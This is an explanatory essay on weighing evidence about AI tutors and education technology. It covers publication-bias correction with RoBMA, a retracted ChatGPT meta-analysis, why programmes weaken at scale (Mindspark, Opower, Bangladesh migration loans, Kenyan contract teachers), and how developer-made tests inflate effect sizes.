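The best way to correct a meta-analysis for publication bias depends on how much selection there was, which analysts don't know before they make the correction. Bartoš, Shanks and colleagues call this a "Catch-22" in *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects*. They prefer to use robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), which Maier, Bartoš and Wagenmakers (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Meta-Analysis*, designed so that analysts need not make an all-or-nothing decision about whether bias exists.

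RoBMA fits a set of models to the same studies. Some assume that nothing is missing, six are selection models with different cut-offs, and others are versions of PET and PEESE. Half of the initial probability goes to models in which the average effect is exactly zero. The software then gives more weight to the models that predicted the results better, and uses those weights to average the estimates.

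RoBMA does well where the truth is known. In *Many Labs 2*, dozens of laboratories repeated classic psychology experiments and reported every result. Bartoš and Schimmack found that RoBMA barely changed the average effect in one of these experiments, from 0.44 to 0.42. In 27 others, it raised only three false alarms. By contrast, it cut the average effect in a review of "social comparison" (telling people how they compare with others to change their behaviour) from 0.17 to −0.01. The original reviewers had used Egger's test and thought bias unlikely.

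RoBMA can also correct too much. Schimmack, who wrote the histogram paper with Bartoš, has since criticised the method in *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on his blog, Replication Index. He simulated studies whose true effects averaged 0.20 but varied widely, then deleted every negative result. RoBMA's estimates averaged 0.065. RoBMA gave moderate evidence that the average effect was exactly zero, which was false, in 31 percent of the simulations, and moderate evidence of an effect in only 6 percent.

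RoBMA shrinks the estimate in two steps. The models that allow an effect assume beforehand that small effects are more likely than large ones, which brought the estimate down to about 0.13. RoBMA then averages that figure with the models that fix the effect at zero, which lowers it further. No software can fully correct for hidden results, because a set of positive results looks much the same whether someone hid the negative ones or there never were any.

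This criticism is serious, but it doesn't justify going back to the plain average, which had a larger error in the simulation. The average observed effect in the surviving studies was 0.44, which overstated the true effect by 0.24, while RoBMA understated it by about 0.14.

Bias corrections can also go wrong when researchers follow good practice. Careful researchers plan larger studies when they expect smaller effects. If they guess well, the funnel plot will be lopsided even though no studies are missing. *A meta-analyst should make informed decisions* reports simulations of this in which RoBMA detected bias that didn't exist and underestimated the effect. Bartoš and Schimmack warn that stopping studies early can distort the results more than unpublished studies do, and that corrected estimates are then often too low.

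A corrected average therefore depends on assumptions about studies missing from the literature. Bartoš, Shanks and colleagues report that more than half of the meta-analyses in psychology notably overstate the size of the effect, but they used RoBMA to get that figure, so it is too high if RoBMA overcorrects.

### The ChatGPT review that a journal retracted

On 6 May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University in China published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a journal from the publisher of *Nature*. They reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g, which includes a small correction for sample size). That would be more than four times Kraft's threshold for a large effect. They also suggested that governments could introduce policies to promote ChatGPT in education.

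Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, told 404 Media that people had opened the paper almost 400,000 times within a month, partly because influential people shared it as hard evidence (*'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, 2026).

Wang and Fan checked for selective publication and thought it a minor risk. They used a funnel plot and a "fail-safe N", the number of unpublished studies with no effect needed to make the pooled result non-significant. That number is large whenever the published effects are large, even if selective publication inflated them.

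Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher, pointed out that 33 of the studies had fewer than 35 students using ChatGPT, according to Government Technology's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026). With 35 students in each group, a simple comparison of test scores is statistically significant only if the estimated difference is at least 0.47 SD. Tuomi also told 404 Media that a decent study takes many months to set up and usually a year or more to publish, so research done within weeks of ChatGPT's release was unlikely to be good.

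Two groups of critics responded within weeks and found different faults. František Bartoš, Patrícia Martinková and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers took Wang and Fan's data as given and corrected for selective publication. In *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, which appeared six days after the original, they reported that the correction greatly reduced the effects and removed the evidence for a benefit.

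Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, of the Arctic University of Norway, checked the review's data. Their critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, lists numerous errors in copying figures from the original studies, along with inconsistent reporting. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), they also found that the review included a retracted study and mislabelled several others, and that its own chart of individual results implied an average nearer 0.5 than the reported 0.867.

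The later analysis by Bartoš and Schimmack gives the fullest numbers on missing studies. For the 42 trials that measured learning performance, RoBMA reduced the effect from 0.87 to 0.38, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.94. The histogram showed no sharp drop at the significance line but a moderate one at zero, which suggests that some negative results were missing. Models that included selection predicted the data about three times as well as models without it, which is moderate evidence of selection. Models with an average benefit predicted the data about twice as well as those with none. This is weak evidence for a benefit, so the earlier paper's title, "No Evidence", is a little too strong. If Schimmack's simulation is a guide, 0.38 could even be too low, because RoBMA overcorrected in that simulation when negative results were missing.

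Selective publication is probably not the main reason for the 0.87. If the true effect were 0.10 SD and only significant positive results were published, studies with 35 students per group would average 0.57. Selection alone would produce 0.87 only if the groups were as small as about 15, and the histogram would then show a sharp break at the significance threshold, which it doesn't. The copying errors, and comparison groups whose lessons differed in more than the use of ChatGPT, probably matter at least as much. RoBMA can't fix either problem, because it corrects for missing studies but treats the numbers from the included studies as correct.

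The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publishing it. The notice cites "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermine the editor's confidence in the conclusions, and adds that the authors did not respond to correspondence. By then the paper had 492,000 visits and 270 citations, according to the journal's website. The retraction removes a reason to believe that ChatGPT has a large effect on learning, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT has no effect.

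### 1,840 effects from 67 reviews

Wang and Fan's review was one of dozens. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš et al. (2026) gathered 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses of AI and learning. They found strong evidence of severe selective publication. After they corrected for this, the average effect was 0.196 SD, about a third of the uncorrected figure, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.323. Studies from before and after 2023 gave similar results, and no subgroup of studies showed consistent benefits.

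The prediction interval ran from −1.521 to 1.908. If true effects follow a bell curve with that spread, AI harms learning in about four settings out of ten, and in the worst of them it lowers an average student to the 6th percentile. Hardly anyone believes AI is that harmful. Replication Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026) discusses a review with a similar prediction interval, from −1.05 to 1.77, although none of the review's published studies had found a large harmful effect. The post treats such implausible intervals as evidence against the bell-curve assumption.

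The 1,840 effects come from different tools, tests, age groups and comparison conditions, and some of them are probably wrong. The wide interval shows that the studies don't measure a single "effect of AI on learning". The corrected estimate of 0.196 is therefore little help to a school choosing a reading tutor, except as a sign of how far the evidence falls below the 0.6 or so that the uncorrected studies imply.

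*The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, published by Code Acts in Education, quotes researchers who think it plausible that AI helps students learn but argue that existing studies can't establish it. In their view, the evidence "does not warrant concrete recommendations for educational practice or policy". The article also describes Patrick O'Neill's audit of 14 meta-analyses of AI in education, which found that none had adequately checked for selective publication.

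### A more favourable review, on mathematics

Some careful reviews report more positive results. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a living meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics learning, updated every two months. The sixth version, from November 2026, covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants. The average effect is 0.52 SD, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.72.

In a robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), models with selective publication predicted the data only 0.36 times as well as models without it, which lowered the probability of publication bias from the initial 50 percent to 27 percent. This is slight evidence against bias, and the corrected average of 0.50 is almost the same as the uncorrected one. But its interval is much wider, from 0.00 to 0.72. The lower end is exactly zero because RoBMA still assigns a 4 percent probability to models with no average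 effect.

There are good reasons to trust this review more than Wang and Fan's. At least two authors code each study, and the team writes to researchers whose data look implausible and excludes the study if they don't reply. The team also corrects earlier versions of the review. In the sixth version, it dropped one study because it had misread what the control group received, and another because that study's authors had used a different group's data without acknowledgement. The review's studies are also larger, averaging 164 participants.

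Some features of the review may still push the average up. Almost half of the studies (17 of 37) did not use random assignment. The twelve that randomly assigned individual students averaged 0.35 SD (interval 0.05 to 0.67), but the eight that randomly assigned whole classes or schools averaged 0.70 SD, so there is no simple pattern. The review includes preprints under peer review but leaves out theses and unpublished reports, where disappointing results are likely to be, as they were in Kraft and colleagues' review of tutoring. Thirty-seven studies may also be too few to detect moderate selection of favorable results.

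The average also hides how the effect varied with the teacher's role, which matters more to a school than the average does. The estimated effect was 0.68 SD when AI supplemented a teacher's lessons, 0.09 when it replaced the teacher (from only four studies), and 0.21 when neither group had a teacher. The studies differed in other ways too, but a company selling an AI tutor that works without a teacher shouldn't quote the average of 0.52.

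### Programming, where two tests disagree

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 23 studies of programmers and programming students. They preregistered the review, publishing a dated plan of its outcomes and analysis before they knew the results. Productivity, measured by the time taken to finish a task or the amount of code produced, rose by 0.33 standard deviations with AI assistance (interval 0.09 to 0.58). The effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory figure was distinguishable from zero.

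Maier and colleagues ran two checks for selective publication, and the results conflict. Egger's test showed that the funnel plot of productivity studies was strongly lopsided, while trim-and-fill estimated that no studies were missing. They suggest that the lopsidedness reflects real differences between settings. They may well be right, because an AI assistant is better suited to short, self-contained laboratory tasks than to work on a large, old code base. But the plot would be lopsided in the same direction if small laboratory experiments with disappointing results had stayed unpublished, and these two tests cannot separate the explanations. Another hint that the effects may be overstated is that studies with a lower risk of bias averaged 0.08 SD and the others 0.50, though this difference could be due to chance.

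Ten studies with 1,069 participants found an average effect on learning of 0.14 SD, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47, and neither test found signs of missing studies. The effect depended almost entirely on whether students could use AI during the exam. Those who could scored 0.76 SD higher than the comparison group, while those who could not scored 0.06 SD lower, which is indistinguishable from no difference.

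All 23 studies appeared by the end of 2025, and the productivity studies most often used GitHub Copilot, so a buyer can learn little from them about the coding agents of late 2026. Maier and colleagues did find that the pooled productivity effect stayed about the same as newer studies came in, even though the models were improving quickly. But with 16 estimates from such different settings, they could easily have missed a real upward trend.

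### How careful reviews can differ

| Evidence pooled | Plain average | After correction | Interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and learning, 42 trials (Bartoš and Schimmack's reanalysis) | 0.87 | 0.38 | −0.04 to 0.94 |
| AI and learning, 1,840 effects (*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*) | about 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Generative AI and mathematics, 37 studies (Strohmaier and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.00 to 0.72 |
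| Generative AI and learning to program, 10 studies (Maier and colleagues) | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |

The first and third rows both used RoBMA, so the correction method can't explain why one average fell by more than half and the other hardly moved. The difference must come from the studies included. Strohmaier and colleagues included only studies of one subject whose control group did not use generative AI, and they excluded data they could not trust. Most of the 67 reviews behind the second row had looser standards, if O'Neill's audit is representative.

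The corrected results in the table are also closer together than they look. All four intervals include the range from 0.00 to 0.32 SD, so each is compatible with an average benefit of 0.2 SD. If that were the true average for all four, the disagreement between the reviews would mainly be about how much to trust the same sort of evidence. The true averages could equally well differ, because a chatbot that supports a maths teacher is a different intervention from one that writes a student's code.

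Estimates can differ widely even between related subjects. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Boolzen and colleagues of generative AI across science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which found an effect of only 0.076 SD after correction. It included just four mathematics studies, so the two reviews hardly overlap. Strohmaier and colleagues say more research is needed to establish whether selective publication is milder in mathematics.

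A buyer given a pooled figure can skip most of this by asking for the largest preregistered randomised trials in the pool and reading those first. Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers reanalysed the ChatGPT data and called for high-quality preregistered experiments. A trial that assigns 2,000 students to each group and reports its main outcome whatever the result needs no correction for missing results, and the chance error in its estimate will typically be no more than about 0.03 SD.

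## What changes when a programme leaves the pilot?

Even if a pilot's estimate is exactly right, undistorted by luck or unpublished failures, the tool can do less for later users, because the estimate describes particular people served by particular staff. *The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) explains that later users may be people who benefit less, and that the situation may also differ. Different staff may deliver the programme or follow the original less closely, everybody else may react differently, and there may not be enough of whatever the programme needs.

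Al-Ubaydli and colleagues judge a programme by its benefits relative to its costs. By that measure, a programme scales badly if its cost per person doubles while its effect stays the same.

### Early sites differ from later ones

Researchers can end up with unusual participants without meaning to. People who expect to gain a lot from a programme are more willing to join a trial of it, so they are cheaper to recruit. Sometimes researchers choose such participants deliberately. Early studies found that fortified salt reduced anaemia, but a later one in a broader population found no effect, probably because researchers had chosen adolescent women for the early studies.

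Whole sites can be unusual in the same way. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) studied Opower, an American company that sends households a two-page letter comparing their energy use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. Electricity companies pay for the letters, and a lottery at each site decides which households get them. By February 2013 Opower had started 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households. The letter hardly varied between sites, so differences in delivery cannot explain much of the variation in results.

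The letters cut electricity use by 1.67 percent at the first ten sites and by 1.26 percent at the next 101, after an adjustment for how often the letters went out. The later effect was about a quarter smaller, even though the first ten sites included half a million households across the country.

Analysts normally try to correct for differences between early and later households. When Allcott did this in one standard way, the forecast for the later sites rose to 1.92 percent, further from the actual result. It rose because the later sites had more homes with electric heating, and such homes save more. The household data did not capture whatever made the later sites respond less. For a nationwide programme, the forecasts would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

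Allcott found several reasons for the decline. Electricity companies often started with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut. Companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more. For-profit companies mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and their customers responded less, perhaps because they trusted the company less. It is sensible to start where a programme works best, but the early results are then a poor guide to how well it will work elsewhere.

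In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to treat hardening of the main artery in the neck. Only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates could take part. After the trials reported good results, use of the operation nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that had not taken part. For some patients at those hospitals, drugs might have been the better choice. A hospital that buys a diagnostic AI tool tested only at leading teaching hospitals should likewise worry that its own results will be worse.

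Trials from elsewhere can still be a better guide for a buyer than a local before-and-after comparison. In the Opower data, lottery results from other sites predicted a site's true effect better than a non-lottery comparison at that site did.

### Staff with different incentives

In northern Bangladesh, poor rural families regularly go short of food in the weeks before the main harvest. Many send someone to work elsewhere in the country, but others cannot afford the journey. A programme called No Lean Season offered them a small loan to cover transport and a few nights' lodging.

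*Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the 2008 and 2014 pilots, the loan offer raised the share of households that sent a migrant by 25 to 40 percentage points, from about 35 percent. VoxDev's *The path to scale* gives a slightly smaller rise for the initial trial, from 36 to 58 percent. In 2017 and 2018, a local lender offered the loans to more than 150,000 households a year. The 2018 offer raised migration by 12 points in the districts where the pilots had taken place and had no effect in neighbouring districts, and the 2017 results were worse.

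Mitchell and colleagues think the main problem was who got the loans. In a hypothetical village of 100 poor households, 35 will send a migrant anyway, 25 will send one only with a loan, and 40 will send nobody. A loan officer has 40 loans. If the officer spreads them evenly among the 60 households that would use one, about 17 extra people migrate. If the officer starts with the 35 households that already plan to send someone, only 5 extra people migrate. The officer's records show 40 loans and 40 migrants in both cases.

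The lender judged its loan officers by how many migration loans they made, which rewarded them for choosing households that already planned to migrate. The Economist's *More is less* reports that many recruiters seem to have had a target of 450 migrants each. In the pilots, officers covered fewer households and had closer supervision.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Just over half of the households that should have received an offer in 2018 remembered one, and households with a history of migration were more likely to remember. From these answers, Mitchell and colleagues estimate that officers put nearly twice as much effort into households that would have migrated anyway as into those that needed the loan to migrate. Low coverage may matter as much as poor targeting. Even without mistargeting, a 25-point effect would have fallen to about 13 points if officers had reached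 a random half of the households. Neither explanation accounts well for the lack of effect in the new districts, where households had similar incomes, education and migration histories.

Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh*, conclude that administration can limit a programme at scale even if the service hardly changes. Software companies can create the same problem by rewarding staff for the number of active accounts. Staff will then do best by signing up keen users, who may need the tool least.

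### Reactions that a pilot is too small to cause

A large programme can change the conditions around it. In Bangladesh, thousands of extra migrants might have pushed down wages or taken each other's jobs. To test this, Mitchell and colleagues left some villages without loans in areas where most villages had them. Migration from those villages rose slightly, so competition for jobs does not explain why the programme disappointed.

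In Kenya, the reaction to expanding a programme beyond its pilot was political. The country was short of 61,000 primary teachers, and the government planned to hire some on cheap fixed-term contracts, renewable for those who performed well. Earlier trials run by charities had found that such teachers raised test scores. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) used a lottery to divide 192 state schools into three equal groups. Each school in the first group got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, each school in the second got one through the education ministry on the same contract, and schools in the third got none.

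Teachers hired through World Vision raised scores by 0.18 SD, while those hired through the ministry had no measurable effect. The difference was statistically significant. Both groups had 64 schools, so the number of schools cannot explain it, and differences in the teachers' backgrounds explained little of it.

In October 2010, four months after the trial began, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for all of them. Teachers in the ministry's schools were more likely to identify with the union and less likely to believe that their contracts depended on performance, according to *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The contracts had the same wording, but a teacher who expects a permanent job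 has less reason to worry about renewal. Bold and colleagues found no sign of this effect in the World Vision schools.

The ministry also ran the programme less well:

| | World Vision | Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Contract teachers present in class | 73% | 63% |
| Average delay in pay | 2 months | 3 months |
| Schools that received a monitoring visit | 96% | 85% |

Longer pay delays were associated with smaller gains in test scores, but the association for fewer monitoring visits was not statistically significant. Bold and colleagues are more tentative about these explanations than about the test scores.

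The trial also varied pay, hiring and training for the parents' committees that oversaw the teachers. Some versions worked under the ministry. The best version, with higher pay, committee training and central hiring, raised scores by 0.53 SD. Only four schools had it, and it was the best of eight, so the winner's curse has probably inflated the figure. The government did not adopt that version for the national programme.

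### Scarce inputs and cheaper versions

A pilot can hire the best people available, but a national programme may need more good people than there are. A large randomised trial in Tennessee found that smaller classes raised test scores. California then cut class sizes statewide and had to hire many teachers at once. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite research showing that the new teachers who had neither experience nor full certification reduced the benefit, especially in schools with many poor and minority students. California could have offered higher pay to attract better teachers, but the programme would then have cost more.

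Sometimes a wider rollout barely changes what happens in the classroom. After its own trial of smaller classes, Tennessee gave its poorest districts money to reduce class sizes. The average class went from 26 students to 25, and scores did not improve.

Some programmes get cheaper as they grow. A programme to improve behaviour in American schools, for example, became cheaper once states trained their own coaches. An AI tutor is more likely to run short of staff who get students to use it than of teaching material.

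A government with a limited budget may cut parts of a programme to reduce its cost. Jason Kerwin and Rebecca Thornton (2021) studied a Ugandan programme that taught children to read in their mother tongue. The full version was highly effective, but *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) describes a reduced-cost version as having "sharply negative effects". Kerwin and Thornton stress that the results depended on the outcome measure as well as the inputs, so the harm may not have extended to every skill. Still, a buyer cannot assume that half the support will deliver half the benefit. A reduced version may disrupt the old way of teaching without providing enough help to make the new one work.

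### Mindspark, after school and in school

Mindspark, an adaptive learning program made by the Indian company Educational Initiatives, is a rare case in which researchers tested a product in a pilot, redesigned its delivery for ordinary schools, and tested it again. The software gives each student a diagnostic test and sets work at that student's level. This matters in India because classes mix students at very different levels. In the schools Muralidharan and Singh studied, the average eighth grader was at a fourth-grade level in maths, and some were at a second-grade level.

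The pilot took place at after-school centres in Delhi that existed to deliver Mindspark. The 314 students who were offered the software had all expressed interest in it, and the sessions came on top of their normal lessons. Their maths scores rose by 0.37 SD in 4.5 months.

Public schools could not copy this model because they had no spare hours, too few computers and no dedicated teaching staff, and the cost per student was too high. Educational Initiatives, the researchers and the state government of Rajasthan changed almost everything except the software. Each class got six computer periods a week, which replaced a quarter of maths and Hindi lessons in primary grades and up to half in middle school. Where there were not enough computers, two students at a similar level shared one, each with their own headphones. Teachers were supposed to attend and help. Each school also got a lab assistant,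 paid about $150 a month, who looked after the machines and helped students log in but did no teaching. The job needed no special skills, so the programme would not run out of candidates as it grew.

A lottery within pairs of similar schools gave this version to 40 schools, with another 40 as controls.

| | After-school pilot | In-school version |
|---|---|---|
| Place and start | Delhi, 2015 | Rajasthan, 2017 |
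| Students offered Mindspark | 314 volunteers | about 6,500, in whole classes |
| Grades | 6 to 9 | 1 to 8 |
| Effect on lessons | extra study time | replaced some lessons |
| Maths gain after 4 to 5 months | 0.37 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Hindi gain after 4 to 5 months | 0.23 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Maths gain after 18 months | not tested | 0.22 SD |
| Hindi gain after 18 months | not tested | 0.20 SD |
| Cost per student per year | $180 | $41, then $37 |

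According to J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India*, these schools belonged to a group with better facilities than most public primary schools, and Educational Initiatives picked 80 with room for a computer lab. The results may not carry over to schools with worse facilities.

### Gains per month

Mindspark's pilot produced a gain of 0.082 SD a month over 4 to 5 months. After the same length of time, the in-school version had produced 0.15 SD, or about 0.033 a month, which is 41 percent of the pilot's rate. Dividing the in-school version's headline gain by its full duration gives only 0.012 SD a month, which makes the pilot's rate nearly seven times as high. Most of that sevenfold difference comes from the different lengths of the trials.

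The monthly rate of gain falls over time because students forget. Muralidharan and Singh estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of a gain in test scores lasts from one year to the next. About 0.10 of the first 0.15 SD would therefore have remained a year later. The second year added about 0.14, for a total of 0.24, close to the 0.22 they measured. In the third year, about 0.14 of the 0.22 would have remained and the programme added another 0.10, which matches the 0.24 SD they measured. Extending the pilot's monthly rate to a full year would predict a gain of almost 1 SD, which nobody should expect. Buyers should be equally wary when a seller turns a six-week result into an annual one.

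Even the comparison at 4 to 5 months is rough. The trials used different tests and covered different grades, and the standard deviations come from different groups of students. Too many things changed at once to tell how much of the drop came from including students who hadn't volunteered, sharing computers, or losing ordinary lessons.

### Better value, but no better exam results

The in-school version had about 41 percent of the pilot's effect on maths and nearly half its effect on Hindi, at 23 percent of the cost. Per dollar, that is about 1.8 times the maths gain and 2.1 times the Hindi gain, which fits Muralidharan and Singh's conclusion that it was twice as cost-effective. The savings came from keeping the computers busy, paying no rent, and using teachers whom the state already employed. The cost figures assume that the computers last five years and that the software costs $2 per child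 per year. Educational Initiatives provided the software free during the trial but has promised to charge the $2 price in future large government programmes.

The gains did not show up in school exams. Mindspark had no significant effect on maths or Hindi scores in the standard grade 5 and grade 8 exams, and the estimates were slightly negative. This may be because most of the eighth graders were behind in maths, and Mindspark taught them at their own level. In its usage records, more than 97 percent of the maths questions it gave them were below grade level. A student who moves from fourth-grade to fifth-grade maths has made real progress, but an eighth-grade exam will barely measure it. This evidence gives a state good reason to buy Mindspark to help students catch up on the basics, but no reason to buy it to raise exam results.

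Replacing lessons with software has often failed. Muralidharan and Singh list earlier attempts in India, Brazil and Colombia that had no effect or a negative one. Personalisation itself may also not explain the gains. *Which Students Benefit from Personalized Learning* (de Barros and Ganimian, 2021) covers 1,528 students from 15 Indian public schools. All of them used adaptive software, and a lottery decided whether it set work at their own level or at their official grade level. After nine months, personalised work had made no difference to the average student's maths, though students who started with low scores gained 0.22 SD from it. In Rajasthan, strong and weak students gained about equally. Part of Mindspark's benefit may therefore come from good explanations, quick feedback and steady practice, which any decent program could provide.

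### What happened when lab staff were cut

The lab assistants were the largest running cost, so in July 2019, at the start of the third year, the programme began sharing each one among three or four schools. Use of Mindspark fell by about half. The people running the programme saw this in the usage records and worked with the schools to fix it, and use had recovered by November. Use over the whole year was about 15 percent lower than the year before.

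The programme's added gain over a year fell from 0.14 to 0.10 SD in maths and from 0.12 to 0.07 in Hindi. These estimates rely on statistical adjustment as well as the lottery, and the falls could be due to chance. Each hour on the software was associated with about the same gain as before, so Muralidharan and Singh attribute the decline to lower use. Lower use can explain only part of the decline, since a 15 percent cut would reduce the maths gain from 0.14 to about 0.12. The rest may be chance, or students may have concentrated less with fewer adults around.

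The assistants probably mattered because teachers were often absent from the computer lab, where observers found one only about half the time. Supervised sessions also increased students' use of Khan Academy in the experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues. Without staff to supervise them, students may barely use a tool, as has happened with some AI tutors.

### Redesign and retest

Muralidharan and Singh recommend three stages. A small trial first shows that the core idea can work. The developers then redesign the programme for the limits it will face in ordinary use, and a second trial tests that version. The programme expands only after that, with continued monitoring. They argue that many programmes fail because they skip the second trial. A hospital can give patients the same pill that the trial tested, but a school programme usually has to change as it grows, so a successful pilot is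 stronger evidence for the core idea than for the version a school will get.

By 2024–25, Mindspark was in 2,217 government schools with more than 266,000 students. Some recent deployments have the equivalent of one lab assistant for eight schools, and neither trial tested staffing that thin. Usage records can show whether students in those schools are still practising, and Muralidharan and Singh recommend them as a cheap early warning.

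Usage records are a good warning only if use and benefit rise and fall together. They did in Rajasthan, where the researchers could check the records against independent tests. In Bangladesh the equivalent record, the number of loans, was misleading because the lender made loans at about the same rate in 2018 as in the pilot, yet the effect on migration was less than half as large. A fall in use is almost always a bad sign, but steady use does not prove that a tool still works, especially if staff have targets for it.

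### The Andhra Pradesh trial

A trial in another Indian state suggests that a programme a government already runs can have large effects. Andhra Pradesh has provided adaptive maths software from the company ConveGenius since 2019, starting with about 520 schools that each got 30 tablets. Researchers led by Michael Kremer compared 60 schools that had the software with 60 that did not, covering about 14,000 students in grades 6 to 9.

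The results were announced in September 2025. *UChicago Study by Michael Kremer Highlights New Insights for EdTech Research* (UChicago Center in Delhi, 2025) reports that students with the software gained nearly two extra years of learning in about 17 months. *Personalised Adaptive Learning (PAL)* (PAL Works, 2026), a brochure from a group that promotes such software, gives the effect as 0.43 SD, nearly twice the Rajasthan result over a similar period. That effect is the difference between a rise of 0.74 SD in schools with the software and 0.31 SD in the others.

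The two descriptions of the gain, 0.43 SD and "two years", agree. Students without the software took 17 months to gain 0.31 SD, so at their pace an extra 0.43 SD would take about 24 months. An effect of 0.43 SD is large, though "two years" makes it sound more impressive than it is, as other conversions into months of learning do.

Chance is unlikely to explain the reported effect. Cupito (2025), in *Scaling the personalized adaptive learning program in Andhra Pradesh, India*, registered the trial with a smallest detectable effect of 0.248 SD. By the usual formula, that implies a standard error of about 0.09 SD, so the reported effect is nearly five standard errors from zero.

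Other doubts are harder to settle because the researchers have so far published only an announcement and registry entries, not a full paper. ConveGenius helped to organise the event at which Kremer presented the results. The trial was registered in January 2025, eighteen months after it began. According to an updated entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), the American Economic Association's public record of trials, the 60 schools with the software came from the 500 or so already in the programme. A school's chance of selection depended on how much it had used the software in the previous two years. The entry does not make clear whether schools that used it heavily were more likely to be chosen, or whether the comparison schools came from the same pool. If the researchers favoured heavy users and did not correct for it, the result would overstate the effect in a typical school.

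The students also took the final test on tablets, which may have favoured those who had practised on tablets for more than a year. The researchers have since gone back to 40 schools from each group to compare results on paper and on tablets. They are also running an experiment in 524 schools, using a lottery to decide which schools get more frequent visits from support staff. It will show how much the visits affect use of the software, for which there was only suggestive evidence from Mindspark's third year.

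## Does the result depend on what was measured and compared?

The researchers in Andhra Pradesh went back to 80 schools because a test on tablets may favour students who have practised on tablets. Evaluators also choose what the comparison group does, when to measure, and which unit to report the result in. Readers of the headline rarely hear about these choices, each of which can enlarge the reported benefit or even create one.

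### Who wrote the test

Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin analysed 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies in the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection of reviewed education research. As EdCentral explains, they sorted the outcome measures by who wrote them and how much they covered. Independent measures were either broad, covering a whole subject, or narrow, covering one part of it. The programme's developer or the study's authors wrote the rest, and both kinds count here as developer-made tests.

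Average effects were larger on developer-made tests than on independent ones, and differences in study quality, delivery or type of programme did not explain why. Even among independent tests, Wolf and Harbatkin found a larger median effect on narrow tests (0.17 SD) than on broad ones (0.10 SD), according to Sims, Anders and colleagues in *Experimental education research*.

Writing in HuffPost about an earlier analysis of the same collection, the education researcher Robert Slavin reported average effects of 0.52 SD on tests made by researchers or developers and 0.19 SD on independent tests. Differences between programmes could explain that gap, but Slavin's team also compared the two kinds of test within the same studies, where the gap averaged 0.48 SD in reading and 0.45 SD in maths. The students and lessons were the same, so the difference must come from the tests.

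Suppose a program teaches 50 words. On the developer's test of 20 of those words, its students know 12 on average and the comparison group knows 9. With a standard deviation of 4 words, the effect is 0.75 SD. An independent vocabulary test has 60 words, only two of which are among the 50. The same learning adds 0.3 words to the average score on that test, and with a standard deviation of 10 words, the effect is 0.03 SD. Both results are correct, and both reflect a gain of seven or eight words, which is useful if those words matter but is a poor reason to expect better reading.

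Slavin regarded developer-made tests as worse than worthless for comparing groups, because they often contain material that only one group was taught or question formats that only that group has practised. But Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, point out that an independent test can also miss real learning if it is too far from what a programme teaches. Mindspark's eighth graders, for example, made progress in maths well below their grade level, and their grade-level exam hardly measured it.

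Gilbert and Soland used students' answers to individual questions, from 54 outcomes in 32 trials, to look for the cause of the gap. If developer-made tests get their large effects from a few questions that closely match the lessons, gains on those questions should be much bigger than on the rest. Uneven gains did go with larger effects, but adjusting for them reduced the gap between the two kinds of test only from 0.14 to 0.12 SD, leaving most of it unexplained. Still, in one trial they cite, dropping a single question cut the effect by 40 percent.

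The right test depends on the decision. Sims and colleagues argue that a test closely matched to the intervention is best for finding out whether an idea works at all. In one experiment they describe, prompting undergraduates to explain a mathematical proof to themselves raised their scores on a purpose-written comprehension test by 0.95 SD. That is good evidence for the idea, but a university can't tell from it whether the training is worth its cost or better than something else. A buyer should want results from both a closely matched test and an independent one. A gain on the developer's test alone suggests that students learned what the tool taught, but a seller who promises better reading or maths needs an independent test of those skills.

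The pattern also appears in software that resembles AI tutors. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis of American studies of adaptive tutoring software, found an average effect of 0.48 SD on researcher-made tests and 0.20 SD on standardised ones. The higher figure comes from only 16 results, and its interval runs from −0.15 to 1.12, so this gap could be due to chance.

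### What the other group was doing

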